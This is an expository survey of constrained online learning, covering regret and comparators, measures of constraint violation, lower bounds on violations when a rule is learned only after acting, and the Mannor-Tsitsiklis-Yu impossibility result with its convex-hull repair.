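# Learning under safety rules that are revealed only after acting: impossibility results and the guarantees that remain

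## The problem of acting before the rule is known

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies sequences of decisions in which the learner sees the consequences of each decision only after making it. In constrained online learning, the learner also finds out only after acting which rule applied and how far the action broke it. In *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, Yu, Lee and Lee (2026) list several settings where this problem arises, including advertising under a budget, investment under a risk limit and recommendation under fairness requirements.

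Most of the results concern a version called constrained online convex optimization (COCO). The learner tries to keep both its losses and its rule violations low, but these goals usually conflict. How much an algorithm can guarantee about both depends surprisingly heavily on the definitions.

### The protocol

*Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2024) uses a protocol that is standard in the field. Each round $t$ runs as follows.

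1. The learner picks an action $x_t$ from a set that it knows in advance.
2. A loss function $f_t$ and a constraint function $g_t$ appear. The learner pays $f_t(x_t)$. The action satisfied the rule if $g_t(x_t) \le 0$, and a positive value is the amount by which it broke the rule.
3. The learner updates its method of choosing and moves on to round $t+1$.

The horizon, $T$, is the number of rounds. The protocol does not block forbidden actions, and the learner cannot check whether an action is forbidden before taking it. The theory therefore treats rule-breaking as a quantity to keep small.

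In Sinha and Vaze's experiment, a small neural network scores credit card transactions for fraud, and the true label of each transaction arrives after the score. Each legitimate transaction supplies a loss that penalizes a high score, and each fraudulent one supplies a constraint that requires a fraud probability close to 1. Only 492 of the 284,807 transactions are fraudulent, so most rounds give the network no new information about the constraint.

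The theorems assume that the learner chooses from a bounded convex set of points with $d$ coordinates, and that the functions are convex with bounded slope. Convexity guarantees that a blend of two permitted actions is also permitted. If a round has several rules, a single $g_t$ equal to the largest of their values can usually replace them. If the learner has a finite set of separate actions, $x_t$ lists the probabilities with which it draws each one.

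Settings differ in how much the learner sees after acting. With exact feedback, it sees the whole function $g_t$, and so knows how every other action would have fared. This can require little information. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) gives the example of network resource allocation, where the rule is often linear, $a_t \cdot x \le b_t$, so the learner needs only $a_t$ and $b_t$ to know the whole rule. With action-only feedback, which most papers call bandit feedback, the learner sees only the value $g_t(x_t)$ for the action it took.

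With noisy feedback, the learner sees the value of $g_t$ plus a random error. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, explains why errors in the value are especially harmful. The learner can tell from the slope of $g_t$ which way to move, but needs the value to locate the limit, because adding a constant to $g_t$ changes which actions the rule permits without changing the slope.

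The rules may be stochastic, with each $g_t$ drawn independently from one fixed distribution that the learner does not know. They may instead be adversarial, meaning that they can change arbitrarily from round to round. Papers describe this case as an adversary picking the functions, which means that a guarantee must hold for every possible sequence.

Adversaries differ in what they see before choosing the functions of a round. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence before round 1. *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2022) studies an adversary that can react to past play but chooses the functions of round $t$ without seeing $x_t$. Sinha and Vaze, like Aggarwal, allow the adversary to see $x_t$ first. The difference matters most for a learner that randomizes among separate actions, because randomizing gives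 no protection against an adversary that sees which action was drawn.

### Regret and the comparator

Losses mean little on their own, since some sequences are expensive for everybody. The usual yardstick is regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of one fixed action $x^*$ chosen in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \big[f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_T(x_T)\big] - \big[f_1(x^*) + \dots + f_T(x^*)\big].$$

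The action $x^*$ is the comparator. A good result is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than $T$. For example, regret of $\sqrt{T}$ is 100 over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over a million, so the average regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

Regret can be negative, because a learner that breaks rules may well lose less than a comparator that keeps them. It is also computed from the functions that actually appeared. Aggarwal notes that if the adversary reacts to the learner, regret does not account for the different functions that would have appeared had the learner played $x^*$ all along.

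The achievable guarantees depend heavily on which actions may serve as comparator. For adversarial rules, the comparator is usually an action that satisfies the rule in every round. Common feasibility is the assumption that at least one such action exists. Sinha and Vaze liken it to realizability in learning theory, the assumption that some candidate explanation fits all the data. Geometrically, the set of actions that have satisfied every rule so far can only shrink as rounds go by, and common feasibility means that this set never becomes empty. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026) use this geometric interpretation in *Breaking the $O(\sqrt{T})$ Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier*.

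A more demanding benchmark lets the comparator be any action whose constraint values sum to at most zero over all $T$ rounds, so violations in some rounds can be offset by slack in others. This benchmark is harder to compete with because it admits more actions. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved in 2009 that when the rules are adversarial, no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear regret against it and sublinear violation.

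Stochastic rules require another comparator, an action that satisfies the rule in expectation. Yu and colleagues point out that algorithms built for adversarial rules therefore do not carry over automatically. Such an algorithm will run on a stochastic sequence, which is a special case of an arbitrary one, but its regret guarantee covers only comparators that satisfy the rule with probability 1. The best action that satisfies the rule in expectation may not be among them.

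Many theorems also assume that some action satisfies the rules with a margin $\rho > 0$. This assumption is called Slater's condition. In the adversarial setting of *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026), $\rho$ is the largest margin that a single strategy can keep in every round and under every rule.

Bounds that rely on this assumption typically contain a factor $1/\rho$, often hidden inside the constant. Castiglioni and colleagues observe that regret bounds depending on $1/\rho$ can become useless once $\rho$ is as small as $T^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 for 10,000 rounds. Some rules leave no slack. In the fraud example, the constraint value never falls below zero, so $\rho = 0$ however good the network is.

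### Three ways to add up violations

Suppose the constraint values over $T$ rounds are $-1, +1, -1, +1$ and so on, with $T$ even. Whether the learner has broken the rule a lot or not at all depends on how violation is measured, and Aggarwal uses this sequence to separate three measures. The positive part of $a$, written $[a]_+$, is $a$ if $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Definition | Value on $-1, +1, -1, +1, \ldots$ |
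|---|---|---|
| Terminal violation | $\left[\sum_t g_t(x_t)\right]_+$ | 0 |
| Budget violation | largest sum of $g_t(x_t)$ over any run of consecutive rounds, or 0 if every such sum is negative | 1 |
| Hard violation | $\sum_t [g_t(x_t)]_+$ | $T/2$ |

Terminal violation never exceeds budget violation, which never exceeds hard violation. Only budget violation depends on the order of the rounds. If $T = 100$ and all the $-1$s come before all the $+1$s, terminal violation is still 0 and hard violation is still 50, but budget violation rises from 1 to 50 because the interval can start after the last $-1$ and contain only $+1$s.

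Aggarwal explains exactly why that behaviour suits a spending budget. Suppose a reserve, such as a battery or a credit line, starts full. Overspending draws it down, and underspending refills it up to its capacity. The shortfall after each round is the old shortfall plus $g_t(x_t)$, or zero if that sum is negative. On the alternating sequence the shortfall runs 0, 1, 0, 1, so a reserve of size 1 is always enough. On the rearranged sequence the early savings are wasted because the reserve is already full, and fifty withdrawals follow. Budget violation equals the capacity the reserve needs. Terminal violation is a suitable measure only if the final balance is all that matters.

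With a prohibition, however, compliance on some occasions does not make up for violations on others. An employee who must never open a patient's file without consent does not earn the right to open one by leaving others closed. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*, criticize measures that sum first and take the positive part afterwards because they allow a few rounds with plenty of slack to make up for violations in many others. Of the three measures, only hard violation rules this out.

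Even hard violation counts broken prohibitions imperfectly. It adds up the sizes of violations, so ten violations of 0.1 count the same as one of 1. A sublinear bound also allows violations to continue forever, provided they become rare or small.

For randomized learners, Stradi and colleagues compute the positive part from the learner's probabilities and the average rule, not from the action drawn. A learner that tosses a fair coin between an action with value $+1$ and one with value $-1$ then has violation zero, although it takes the forbidden action about half the time. This choice is reasonable because the best permitted strategy may itself be such a mixture, and it would have a large violation if measured on drawn actions. Still, anyone applying such a bound to a real prohibition should check whether it measures violation from the probabilities or from the drawn actions.

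The same name can also refer to different measures. Sinha and Vaze use CCV (cumulative constraint violation) to mean hard violation in their main results, while Aggarwal uses it to mean terminal violation.

### Why nobody can promise zero violations from a standing start

Suppose a learner has two actions, $a$ and $b$, and knows only that a fixed rule permits exactly one of them. It has no observations before the first round, so its probability $p$ of starting with $a$ is the same under either rule. It breaks the rule in the first round with probability $p$ if only $b$ is permitted, and with probability $1-p$ if only $a$ is permitted. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more.

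Better feedback does not help in this example, because it arrives after the learner acts. Common feasibility holds, since one action satisfies the rule in every round, but it does not help either, because the learner does not know which action that is. The learner lacks prior knowledge about the rule. Sridharan and Yoo (2024) allow no violations in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, so they assume that the learner starts with some actions it knows to be safe, and say that learning is impossible otherwise. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) makes the same point about controlling a physical system with unknown dynamics.

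The number of violations a learner can commit before it knows the rule grows with the number of actions. Suppose a fixed rule permits one of $N$ actions, and the learner is told only whether the action it took was permitted. This is the same as guessing a hidden label when told only whether each guess is right, a problem that researchers have worked out in the literature on classification.

For a deterministic learner, the worst case is $N-1$ violations. An adversary can answer "forbidden" to whatever the learner does for $N-1$ rounds. At least one action is still untried, and the adversary can make it the permitted one without contradicting any earlier answer. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024) prove a more general bound by this kind of argument in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*.

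Randomizing helps by about half if the permitted action is settled in advance. A learner that tries the actions in random order finds the permitted one at a position that is equally likely to be any of 1 to $N$, and it commits one violation for each position before that. The average is $(N-1)/2$. No learner can do better on average when the permitted action is uniformly random, as Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, show by a short induction. The first guess is wrong with probability at least $(N-1)/N$. After a wrong guess the learner has used up one violation and faces the same problem with $N-1$ actions, which costs at least $(N-2)/2$ more. So the expected total is at least

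$$\frac{N-1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{N-2}{2}\right) = \frac{N-1}{2}.$$

If only one of 100 actions is allowed, a deterministic learner commits 99 violations in the worst case, and a randomized learner commits 49.5 on average. An adversary who sees each action before settling the rule can also force 99 violations on the randomized learner by answering "forbidden" until only one action is untried.

With exact feedback, the learner sees the whole rule after its first act and knows the permitted action from then on, so it commits at most one violation, however large $N$ is. This bound requires the rule to stay fixed. Suppose instead that each round's rule forbids only the action just taken, until one action is left that no rule has forbidden. Common feasibility holds and the learner sees every rule in full, but it can again commit $N-1$ violations.

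None of these totals grows with $T$, so each is sublinear and the average violation goes to zero as $T$ increases. But if $N$ is larger than $T$, a learner with action-only feedback may break the rule in every round.

The case of a single permitted action is also the harshest one. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, allow any number of safe actions. Their learner tries actions and drops each one the first time it does damage, so it never drops a safe action. If an unsafe action always does damage, the learner takes it at most once. If it does damage only with probability $\mu$, the learner takes it up to $1/\mu$ times on average before dropping it. Five unsafe actions that each do damage one time in ten can thus lead to 50 unsafe choices on average, but no more than five damaging events.

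### A spending limit that the agent learns afterwards

In many problems the actions form a scale. Suppose an agent chooses a spending level $x_t$ between 0 and 1. It prefers to spend more, so its loss is $f_t(x) = -x$. It learns the limit $b_t$, also between 0 and 1, only after spending, and the constraint is $g_t(x) = x - b_t$. Aggarwal uses the same actions and loss, in some cases with a limit of 1/2, to prove lower bounds.

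Suppose first that the limit is always 1/2 and the agent sees it exactly. If the agent starts by spending 1, it overspends by 0.5 once and then settles at 1/2, with hard violation 0.5 and regret $-0.5$. If it starts by spending 0, it never overspends, and its regret is $+0.5$. Unlike the learner with two actions, this agent can avoid violations altogether, because it knows that no limit is below zero and so spending nothing is always allowed.

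Now suppose the limit alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 for 100 rounds. The best fixed action is to spend 0.2 per round if the limit must hold in every round, or 0.5 if it must hold only in total. Spending nothing leaves a margin of at least 0.2 in every round. The table shows the results for an agent that spends the same amount in each round.

| Spending level | Regret against 0.2 | Regret against 0.5 | Terminal violation | Budget violation | Hard violation |
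|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −30 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 15 |
| 1 | −80 | −50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An agent that spends 0.5 each round needs a reserve of only 0.3 if the limit is a budget, but it breaks the limit 50 times if the limit is a prohibition. Spending 0.2 breaks nothing under either reading, but gives up 30 units of spending compared with 0.5, which is feasible in total. If a fair coin sets each round's limit at 0.2 or 0.8, 0.5 is also the best action that respects the limit in expectation. An algorithm whose guarantee covers only actions that are feasible in every round has no guarantee of matching it.

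## The first impossibility result, 2006 to 2009

Hannan proved in 1957 that a learner without constraints can drive its average regret to zero, whatever its opponent does. In *Online Learning with Constraints*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2006) found that this is not true in general when the learner must also keep an average cost below a limit. In the journal version, *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) prove the impossibility with a game small enough to work through by hand. They also identify a weaker goal that the learner can always reach, and show that with a single constraint no better goal is possible.

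### A repeated game with an average limit

In each round the learner picks a row of a table while nature picks a column. "Nature" means whatever determines the column, and the theory assumes nothing about how. The row and column together set a reward and a penalty. The learner knows the whole table and sees each column after acting, so it has exact feedback. Its loss is the negative of the reward, and the constraint value $g_t(x_t)$ is the penalty minus the limit.

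The limit applies only to the average penalty, which must settle at or below it over time. No round is marked as the last, so in effect, wherever the rounds stop, any excess of the total penalty over the total allowed must have grown more slowly than the number of rounds. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu give the example of a wireless transmitter that must limit its average power use. Their experiments concern a computer processor that saves energy by sleeping. If an interrupt arrives during sleep, the user notices a delay, and the limit caps how often this happens on average.

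They also assume that for every mixture of columns, the learner has some mixture of rows that keeps the expected penalty within the limit. Without this assumption, nature could make the task impossible by repeating one bad mixture forever. The assumption is weaker than common feasibility because the permitted mixture of rows may depend on the mixture of columns.

### The reward-in-hindsight

Suppose the learner had known from the start how often each column would appear. It could then have chosen the fixed mixture of rows with the highest average reward among those whose average penalty respects the limit. The reward of that mixture is the reward-in-hindsight. If $q$ gives the frequencies of the columns, $p$ the mixture of rows and $c_0$ the limit, it is

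$$r^*(q) = \max_p \{\, r(p,q) : c(p,q) \le c_0 \,\},$$

where $r(p,q)$ and $c(p,q)$ are the average reward and average penalty. A learner attains $r^*$ if, against any behaviour by nature, its average reward ends up at most a vanishing amount below $r^*$ at the frequencies seen so far, and its average penalty respects the limit in the long run. In the language of regret, this means sublinear regret and sublinear terminal violation together.

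The example of Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu has a limit of 0 and the following table.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Row 2 | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

Row 1 always earns more, but it exceeds the limit when nature plays column 2. Row 2 stays a full unit below the limit whichever column nature plays, so the learner can always obey the rule by playing row 2. Common feasibility therefore holds, and so does Slater's condition, with margin $\rho = 1$.

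Let $q$ now be the fraction of rounds with column 2, and let $\alpha$ be the weight that a fixed mixture puts on row 1. The average reward and penalty are

$$r(\alpha,q) = \alpha - (1-\alpha)q, \qquad c(\alpha,q) = 2\alpha q - 1.$$

Neither falls as $\alpha$ rises, so the best mixture uses as much of row 1 as the limit allows. The limit requires $2\alpha q \le 1$. If $q$ is at most 1/2, even $\alpha = 1$ meets this condition, and the reward is 1. If $q$ is larger, the best choice is $\alpha = 1/(2q)$, and substituting it into the reward gives

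$$r^*(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 0 \le q \le 1/2, \\[4pt] \dfrac12 + \dfrac{1}{2q} - q & \text{if } 1/2 \le q \le 1. \end{cases}$$

The function equals 1 up to the midpoint, then drops to about 0.42 at $q = 3/4$ and to 0 at $q = 1$.

### How nature keeps the learner below the benchmark

A simplified version of the argument uses two blocks of rounds. Nature plays column 2 for 1,000 rounds. Then either the run ends or nature plays column 1 for another 1,000 rounds, and the learner does not know which.

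In column 2, each row's reward equals its penalty, so after the first block the learner's total reward equals its total penalty. If the run ends there, the benchmark is $r^*(1) = 0$ and the learner needs a total penalty near 0. If column 1 follows, the two columns will have appeared equally often, so the benchmark is 1 per round, or 2,000 in total. Playing row 1 throughout would have earned exactly 2,000 with a total penalty of 0, because its 1,000 penalties of $+1$ cancel its 1,000 penalties of $-1$.

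The table shows what happens to learners that use row 1 to different degrees in the first block and always in the second.

| Share of row 1 in the first block | Total penalty after 1,000 rounds | Total reward after 2,000 rounds | Shortfall from benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3/4 | 500 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

The penalty at the halfway point and the final shortfall always add up to at least 1,000, so one of them is at least 500. Both bounds grow in proportion to block length.

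Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu prove the result by turning this into a strategy that nature can repeat forever. *Sequential Decision Making in Non-stationary Environments* (Yu, 2010) sets out the steps of the proof most clearly.

1. Nature plays column 2 for some fixed minimum number of rounds, and then keeps playing it for as long as the learner has used row 1 in more than 3/4 of all rounds so far.
2. Once that share has fallen to 3/4, nature plays column 1 for as many rounds as step 1 lasted.
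3. Nature starts again at step 1.

If the share never falls to 3/4 in some cycle, nature plays column 2 forever. With column 2 alone, the average penalty is $2\alpha - 1$, which exceeds 1/2 when $\alpha$ exceeds 3/4, so the learner breaks the limit by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A learner that respects the limit must therefore eventually bring the share down towards 1/2, passing 3/4 on the way.

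So nature completes infinitely many cycles against any learner that respects the limit. Let $s$ be the number of rounds played when step 1 of some cycle ends, and $t$ the number when step 2 ends. The learner has used row 1 at most $3s/4$ times by round $s$ and at most $t - s$ times after it. Step 2 is no longer than everything that came before it, so $s \ge t/2$. The total number of uses of row 1 by round $t$ is therefore at most

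$$\tfrac34 s + (t - s) = t - \tfrac14 s \le \tfrac78 t.$$

Row 1 earns 1 and row 2 never earns more than 0, so the learner's average reward at the end of each cycle is at most 7/8. Nature has played the two columns equally often by then, so the benchmark is 1. The regret is therefore at least $t/8$ at the end of every cycle, where $t$ is the number of rounds played so far.

The figure 7/8 favors the learner because it counts row 2 as earning 0, although row 2 earns $-1$ in column 2. At the end of the first cycle, the average reward is at most 3/4, as in the middle row of the table.

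In the two-block version, the learner fails because it cannot tell whether later rounds will bring the slack needed to offset a penalty now. Seeing each column just before acting would not help, because reward would still equal penalty in column 2 and the table would not change.

An ordinary learner, which sees the column only after choosing its row, still fails if it knows the length of the run. Suppose it knows that there will be 2,000 rounds and that only the final totals count. Nature again begins with 1,000 rounds of column 2. Because column 1 might fill the rest, the learner has to play row 1 in almost all of these rounds, so its total penalty is near 1,000 at the halfway point. It can then be sure of bringing the penalty back to 0 only by playing row 2 in nearly every remaining round. If nature draws column 2 with probability 1/10 in each of those rounds, every use of row 1 adds 0.2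 to the expected final penalty compared with row 2. A learner that avoids row 1 in the second half ends with a total reward of about 900, while the benchmark is about 1,718.

### Why the shape of the benchmark matters

The impossibility arises because $r^*$ is not convex. Suppose a run consists of phases, where phase $i$ takes up a share $w_i$ of the rounds and the columns appear in it with frequencies $q_i$. A learner that matches the reward-in-hindsight of each phase earns $\sum_i w_i r^*(q_i)$ on average. If $r^*$ were convex, this would be at least $r^*(\sum_i w_i q_i)$, the benchmark for the whole run, so nature would gain nothing by changing the frequencies between phases.

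$r^*$ is always convex when there is no constraint, because it is the largest of several linear functions of $q$, one for each row. A constraint can make the set of permitted mixtures change with $q$, and convexity can then fail. In the example, a phase of column 2 and an equally long phase of column 1 have benchmarks of 0 and 1, which average to 1/2, but the benchmark for the combined run is 1. The combined benchmark is higher because slack from the second phase offsets violations in the first, but a learner in the first phase does not know that this slack is coming.

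Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2014), in *Approachability in Unknown Games*, describe the same difficulty in a wider class of problems where a learner tries to steer several averages at once. The learner must meet the goal along the whole path, but the benchmark can move faster than the learner's averages. In the second block of the example, the benchmark rises from 0 to 1. A learner that respected the limit in the first block starts the second with an average reward of at most 0 and can raise it to at most 1/2.

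The impossibility also depends on the value of the limit. If it were 1, it would never bind, and row 1 would always be the right choice. If it were $-1$, a fixed mixture could use row 1 only if column 2 never appeared. The learner could then attain $r^*$ by playing row 1 until column 2 first appeared and switching permanently to row 2.

### The convex hull as an attainable goal

The obvious repair is to lower the benchmark until it is convex. The convex hull of $r^*$, written $r^c$, is the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds $r^*$. In the example it is the straight line $r^c(q) = 1 - q$. Any convex function that nowhere exceeds $r^*$ is at most 1 at $q = 0$ and at most 0 at $q = 1$, so it cannot rise above this line. The line itself never exceeds $r^*$, because the gap $r^*(q) - (1-q)$ equals $q$ for $q \le 1/2$ and $(1/q - 1)/2$ for $q > 1/2$, and neither is negative. The gap is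 widest at $q = 1/2$, where $r^*$ is 1 and the hull is 1/2.

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu prove that the learner can always attain the hull, with any number of constraints. The hull is never lower than the smallest value of $r^*$, which is the most a learner can secure against a hostile nature. In the example this value is 0, so a learner that attains the hull gains whenever column 1 appears in a fixed share of the rounds.

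The proof relies on approachability, David Blackwell's 1956 theory of games with vector payoffs. The learner wants its average payoff vector to converge to a target set, whatever the opponent does. Blackwell's theorem, as stated in *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (Marinov, Mohri and colleagues, 2026), is that the learner can do this for a closed convex set exactly when every mixed action of the opponent has a mixed response that puts the payoff in the set. This condition is easy to check because the learner responds after seeing the opponent's mixed action, but the guarantee holds even when the learner has to act without seeing it.

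Blackwell's strategy is geometric. Let $x$ be the current average payoff and $y$ the nearest point of the target set. The learner picks a mixture of rows for which the expected payoff, whatever the column, lies on the target's side of the plane that passes through $y$ at right angles to the line from $x$ to $y$. Write $\delta_n$ for the distance to the target after $n$ rounds and $D$ for a bound on how far a single payoff can lie from the target point. Expanding the square gives

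$$n^2\delta_n^2 \le (n-1)^2\delta_{n-1}^2 + D^2,$$

because the choice of mixture makes the cross term zero or negative. Adding up over the rounds gives $\delta_n \le D/\sqrt{n}$.

This applies to a constrained game if the payoff vector consists of the reward, the penalty and a record of which column appeared. Its average then contains the average reward, the average penalty and the column frequencies $q$. The target is the set of triples in which the reward is at least $r^c(q)$ and the penalty is within the limit. This set is convex because $r^c$ is. For any $q$, the mixture that solves the hindsight problem has a reward of $r^*(q)$, which is at least $r^c(q)$, and a penalty within the limit. Blackwell's condition therefore holds, and the learner can approach the set.

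The same argument fails for $r^*$ itself, although every $q$ still has a suitable response. In the example, the set that $r^*$ defines contains the triple with reward 0, penalty 0 and $q = 1$, and the triple with reward 1, penalty $-1$ and $q = 0$. It does not contain their midpoint, which has reward 1/2, penalty $-1/2$ and $q = 1/2$, because $r^*(1/2)$ is 1. A learner that responds well in each of Nature's two blocks ends up at exactly this midpoint.

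### Attaining the hull by forecasting

Approachability shows that a suitable strategy exists, but Blackwell's strategy requires finding the nearest point of the target set in every round. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu knew no efficient way to compute this point, since the hull may have no simple description. They therefore gave a second strategy, which forecasts nature's next move and plays the best permitted response to the forecast.

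The forecasts must be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. In the game, forecasts are calibrated if, over the rounds with roughly the same forecast $q_i$, the columns appear with frequencies close to $q_i$. Some algorithms produce calibrated forecasts even against an adversarial nature, provided they may randomize.

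The proof groups the rounds by forecast. In group $i$, the learner plays the best permitted mixture for $q_i$, and the forecast is right on average, so the learner earns about $r^*(q_i)$ and respects the limit. If $w_i$ is the group's share of all rounds, the overall average reward is about

$$\sum_i w_i\, r^*(q_i) \;\ge\; r^c\Big(\sum_i w_i q_i\Big),$$

and the sum inside the brackets on the right is close to the actual frequencies of the columns. The average penalty is a weighted average of permitted values and is therefore permitted too. The inequality is also the reason why good forecasts get the learner only as far as the hull. In the two-block example, a forecaster that was right in every single round would lead the learner to mix the rows evenly against column 2 and play row 1 against column 1, for an average reward of 1/2.

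The known calibration methods, however, took time exponential in the number of columns, so Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu tested faster substitutes, which had no guarantees, on the processor problem. They used a 90-minute activity trace with more than 500,000 interrupts. Every 16 milliseconds, the controller decided when, if at all, to put the processor to sleep. A forecaster that gave more weight to recent interrupts saved more energy for the same average delay penalty than a method that reweighted the actions by their past performance. Marinov and colleagues report 2025 results showing that no algorithm can produce calibrated forecasts in a number of rounds that is polynomial in both the dimension of nature's choices and the accuracy required.

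*Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (Bernstein and Shimkin, 2013) presents an algorithm that attains the hull without calibrated forecasts. The algorithm keeps two running averages, one of the actual payoffs and one of target payoffs. In each round it takes the direction from the first average to the second and solves an ordinary zero-sum game scored by progress in that direction. The solution gives a mixture of rows to play and a hypothetical mixture of columns. The algorithm then computes the best permitted response to the hypothetical mixture and adds the resulting payoff to the target average.

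The target average is an average of points in the convex set, so it always stays inside the set and the algorithm never has to compute the hull. After $n$ rounds the two averages are at most $D/\sqrt{n}$ apart, so the total violation after $T$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu had obtained an average error of order $T^{-1/3}$ from general theory and knew that no algorithm could improve on $T^{-1/2}$, but had left the gap open.

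In 2009 they also saw no way to treat their problem as online convex optimization, which then assumed a fixed set of permitted actions, and they thought such a reduction unlikely. A connection soon appeared for the hull. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) showed that an algorithm for approaching convex sets can be converted efficiently into a no-regret algorithm for linear losses, and vice versa.

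The hull is a worst-case target, and a learner can sometimes do better when nature varies less. Marinov and colleagues study learners that see the mixture that nature used in each round. If all those mixtures lie in a limited range, the learners approach a smaller target without knowing the range in advance. In the 2×2 game, for example, if nature never gives column 2 a probability above 1/2, the smaller target contains only payoffs with reward 1, which equals $r^*$. Their general algorithm is efficient and has an average error of order $T^{-1/4}$. For games with as few columns as this one, they obtain the optimal order, $T^{-1/2}$.

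### Why no higher goal is possible with one constraint

The drop from $r^*$ to its hull is large in the example. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu prove that, with a single constraint, no learner can attain a continuous function that exceeds the hull anywhere.

Their proof generalizes the two-block construction. At any point $q$, the hull equals, or can be approximated arbitrarily closely by, an average of values $r^*(q_i)$ at points $q_i$ that average to $q$. Nature plays one block for each $q_i$, with length proportional to its weight in the average. For each block, let $f_i(c)$ be the best average reward when the limit is $c$. The slope of $f_i$ at the actual limit measures how much the learner would gain from a slightly looser limit. Nature plays the blocks with the steepest slopes first, and the proof depends on this order.

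The learner has to respect the limit at the end of every block, because nature might stop there. It can save slack in an early block for a later one, but it cannot exceed the limit first and make up for it later. Saving slack does not help, because slack is worth at least as much early as late. So even a learner that knows the whole plan can do no better than use the limit exactly in each block, which earns it the average of the $r^*(q_i)$. In the example, an extra unit of allowed penalty adds a unit of reward against column 2 (slope 1) but nothing against column 1 (slope 0), where row 1 is already permitted. Nature therefore starts with column 2.

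With several constraints, each block has one slope per constraint, and the blocks no longer have a natural order. The 2009 article leaves open whether the hull is still the best possible goal then. Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz later found that learners pursuing several rewards can aim for a higher goal than this kind of convexified benchmark, but their theory gives no improvement for a single reward and a single constraint.

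### When only one side affects the penalty

The impossibility disappears if the penalty depends only on the learner's row. The set of permitted mixtures is then the same for every $q$, so $r^*$ is again the maximum of a collection of linear functions and therefore convex. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu illustrate this with a game in which the penalty is 1 for row 1 and 0 for row 2, whatever the column. The reward is 1 in the top left and bottom right cells and 0 in the others. With a limit of 1/2, the learner may use row 1 at most half the time, and $r^*(q)$ is the larger of $q$ and 1/2. The learner in effect knows the rule in advance, since it can compute each penalty before it acts.

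If the penalty depends only on nature's column, the learner cannot affect it. The assumption that some mixture of rows always respects the limit then implies that every mixture does, so the constraint has no effect and Hannan's result applies. The impossibility can therefore arise only when the penalty depends on both the action and circumstances the learner doesn't control, as it does for most rules that an agent discovers by acting.

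### Which comparators the theorem leaves open

The impossibility holds for terminal violation, and therefore also for budget violation and hard violation. The positive result does not carry over in the same way. Suppose nature draws column 2 with probability 3/4 in every round and the learner plays the best permitted mixture, which puts weight 2/3 on row 1. Its expected penalty is 1/3 when column 2 appears and $-1$ when column 1 does, so the average is 0. But the hard violation grows by 1/4 per round on average, even when computed from the learner's probabilities.

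The benchmark $r^*$ also requires the comparator to satisfy the rule only on average over the whole run. In the two-block example, the comparator plays row 1 throughout and breaks the limit in half the rounds. The theorem does not rule out competing with fixed mixtures that satisfy the rule in every round. In the example, the best such mixture weights the two rows equally and earns an average reward of $(1-q)/2$, half the hull.

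A learner that attains the hull already matches every fixed mixture that satisfies the rule in every column. The average reward of such a mixture is a linear function of $q$ that never exceeds $r^*$. Because a linear function is convex, it never exceeds the hull either. Work from 2017 onwards avoided the impossibility by using comparators that must satisfy the rule in every round or over short stretches of rounds.

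## Weaker benchmarks that make learning possible again, 2017 to 2026

### A comparator that satisfies the rule in every round

Sun, Dey and Kapoor (2016) extended the 2009 impossibility result to online convex optimization in *Risk-Aware Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Bandits*. The action $x_t$ is the learner's mixture of rows, and each column supplies a linear loss and a linear constraint. Nature's strategy and the $t/8$ bound on regret still apply, so a learner cannot compete with actions that satisfy the rule only on average, even when every function is linear.

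Sun and colleagues therefore allow only comparators that satisfy the rule in every round, and assume that at least one exists. Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ against these comparators and terminal violation of order $T^{3/4}$.

Such algorithms attach a weight $\lambda_t \ge 0$ to the rule, raise the weight after violations, and run an ordinary no-regret method on the combined loss $f_t + \lambda_t g_t$. The method competes with the comparator's combined loss, which includes the sum $\sum_t \lambda_t g_t(x^*)$. Requiring $x^*$ to satisfy the rule in every round helps because this sum can then never be positive, whatever the weights are. If $x^*$ satisfies the rule only in total, the sum can be large. Suppose $x^*$ breaks the rule by 1 for 100 rounds while the weight is 10, and then stays 1 below the limit for 100 rounds while the weight is 2. Its constraint values sum to zero,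 but the weighted sum is 800. The learner may then have low regret on the combined losses even though it loses far more than $x^*$ on the actual losses.

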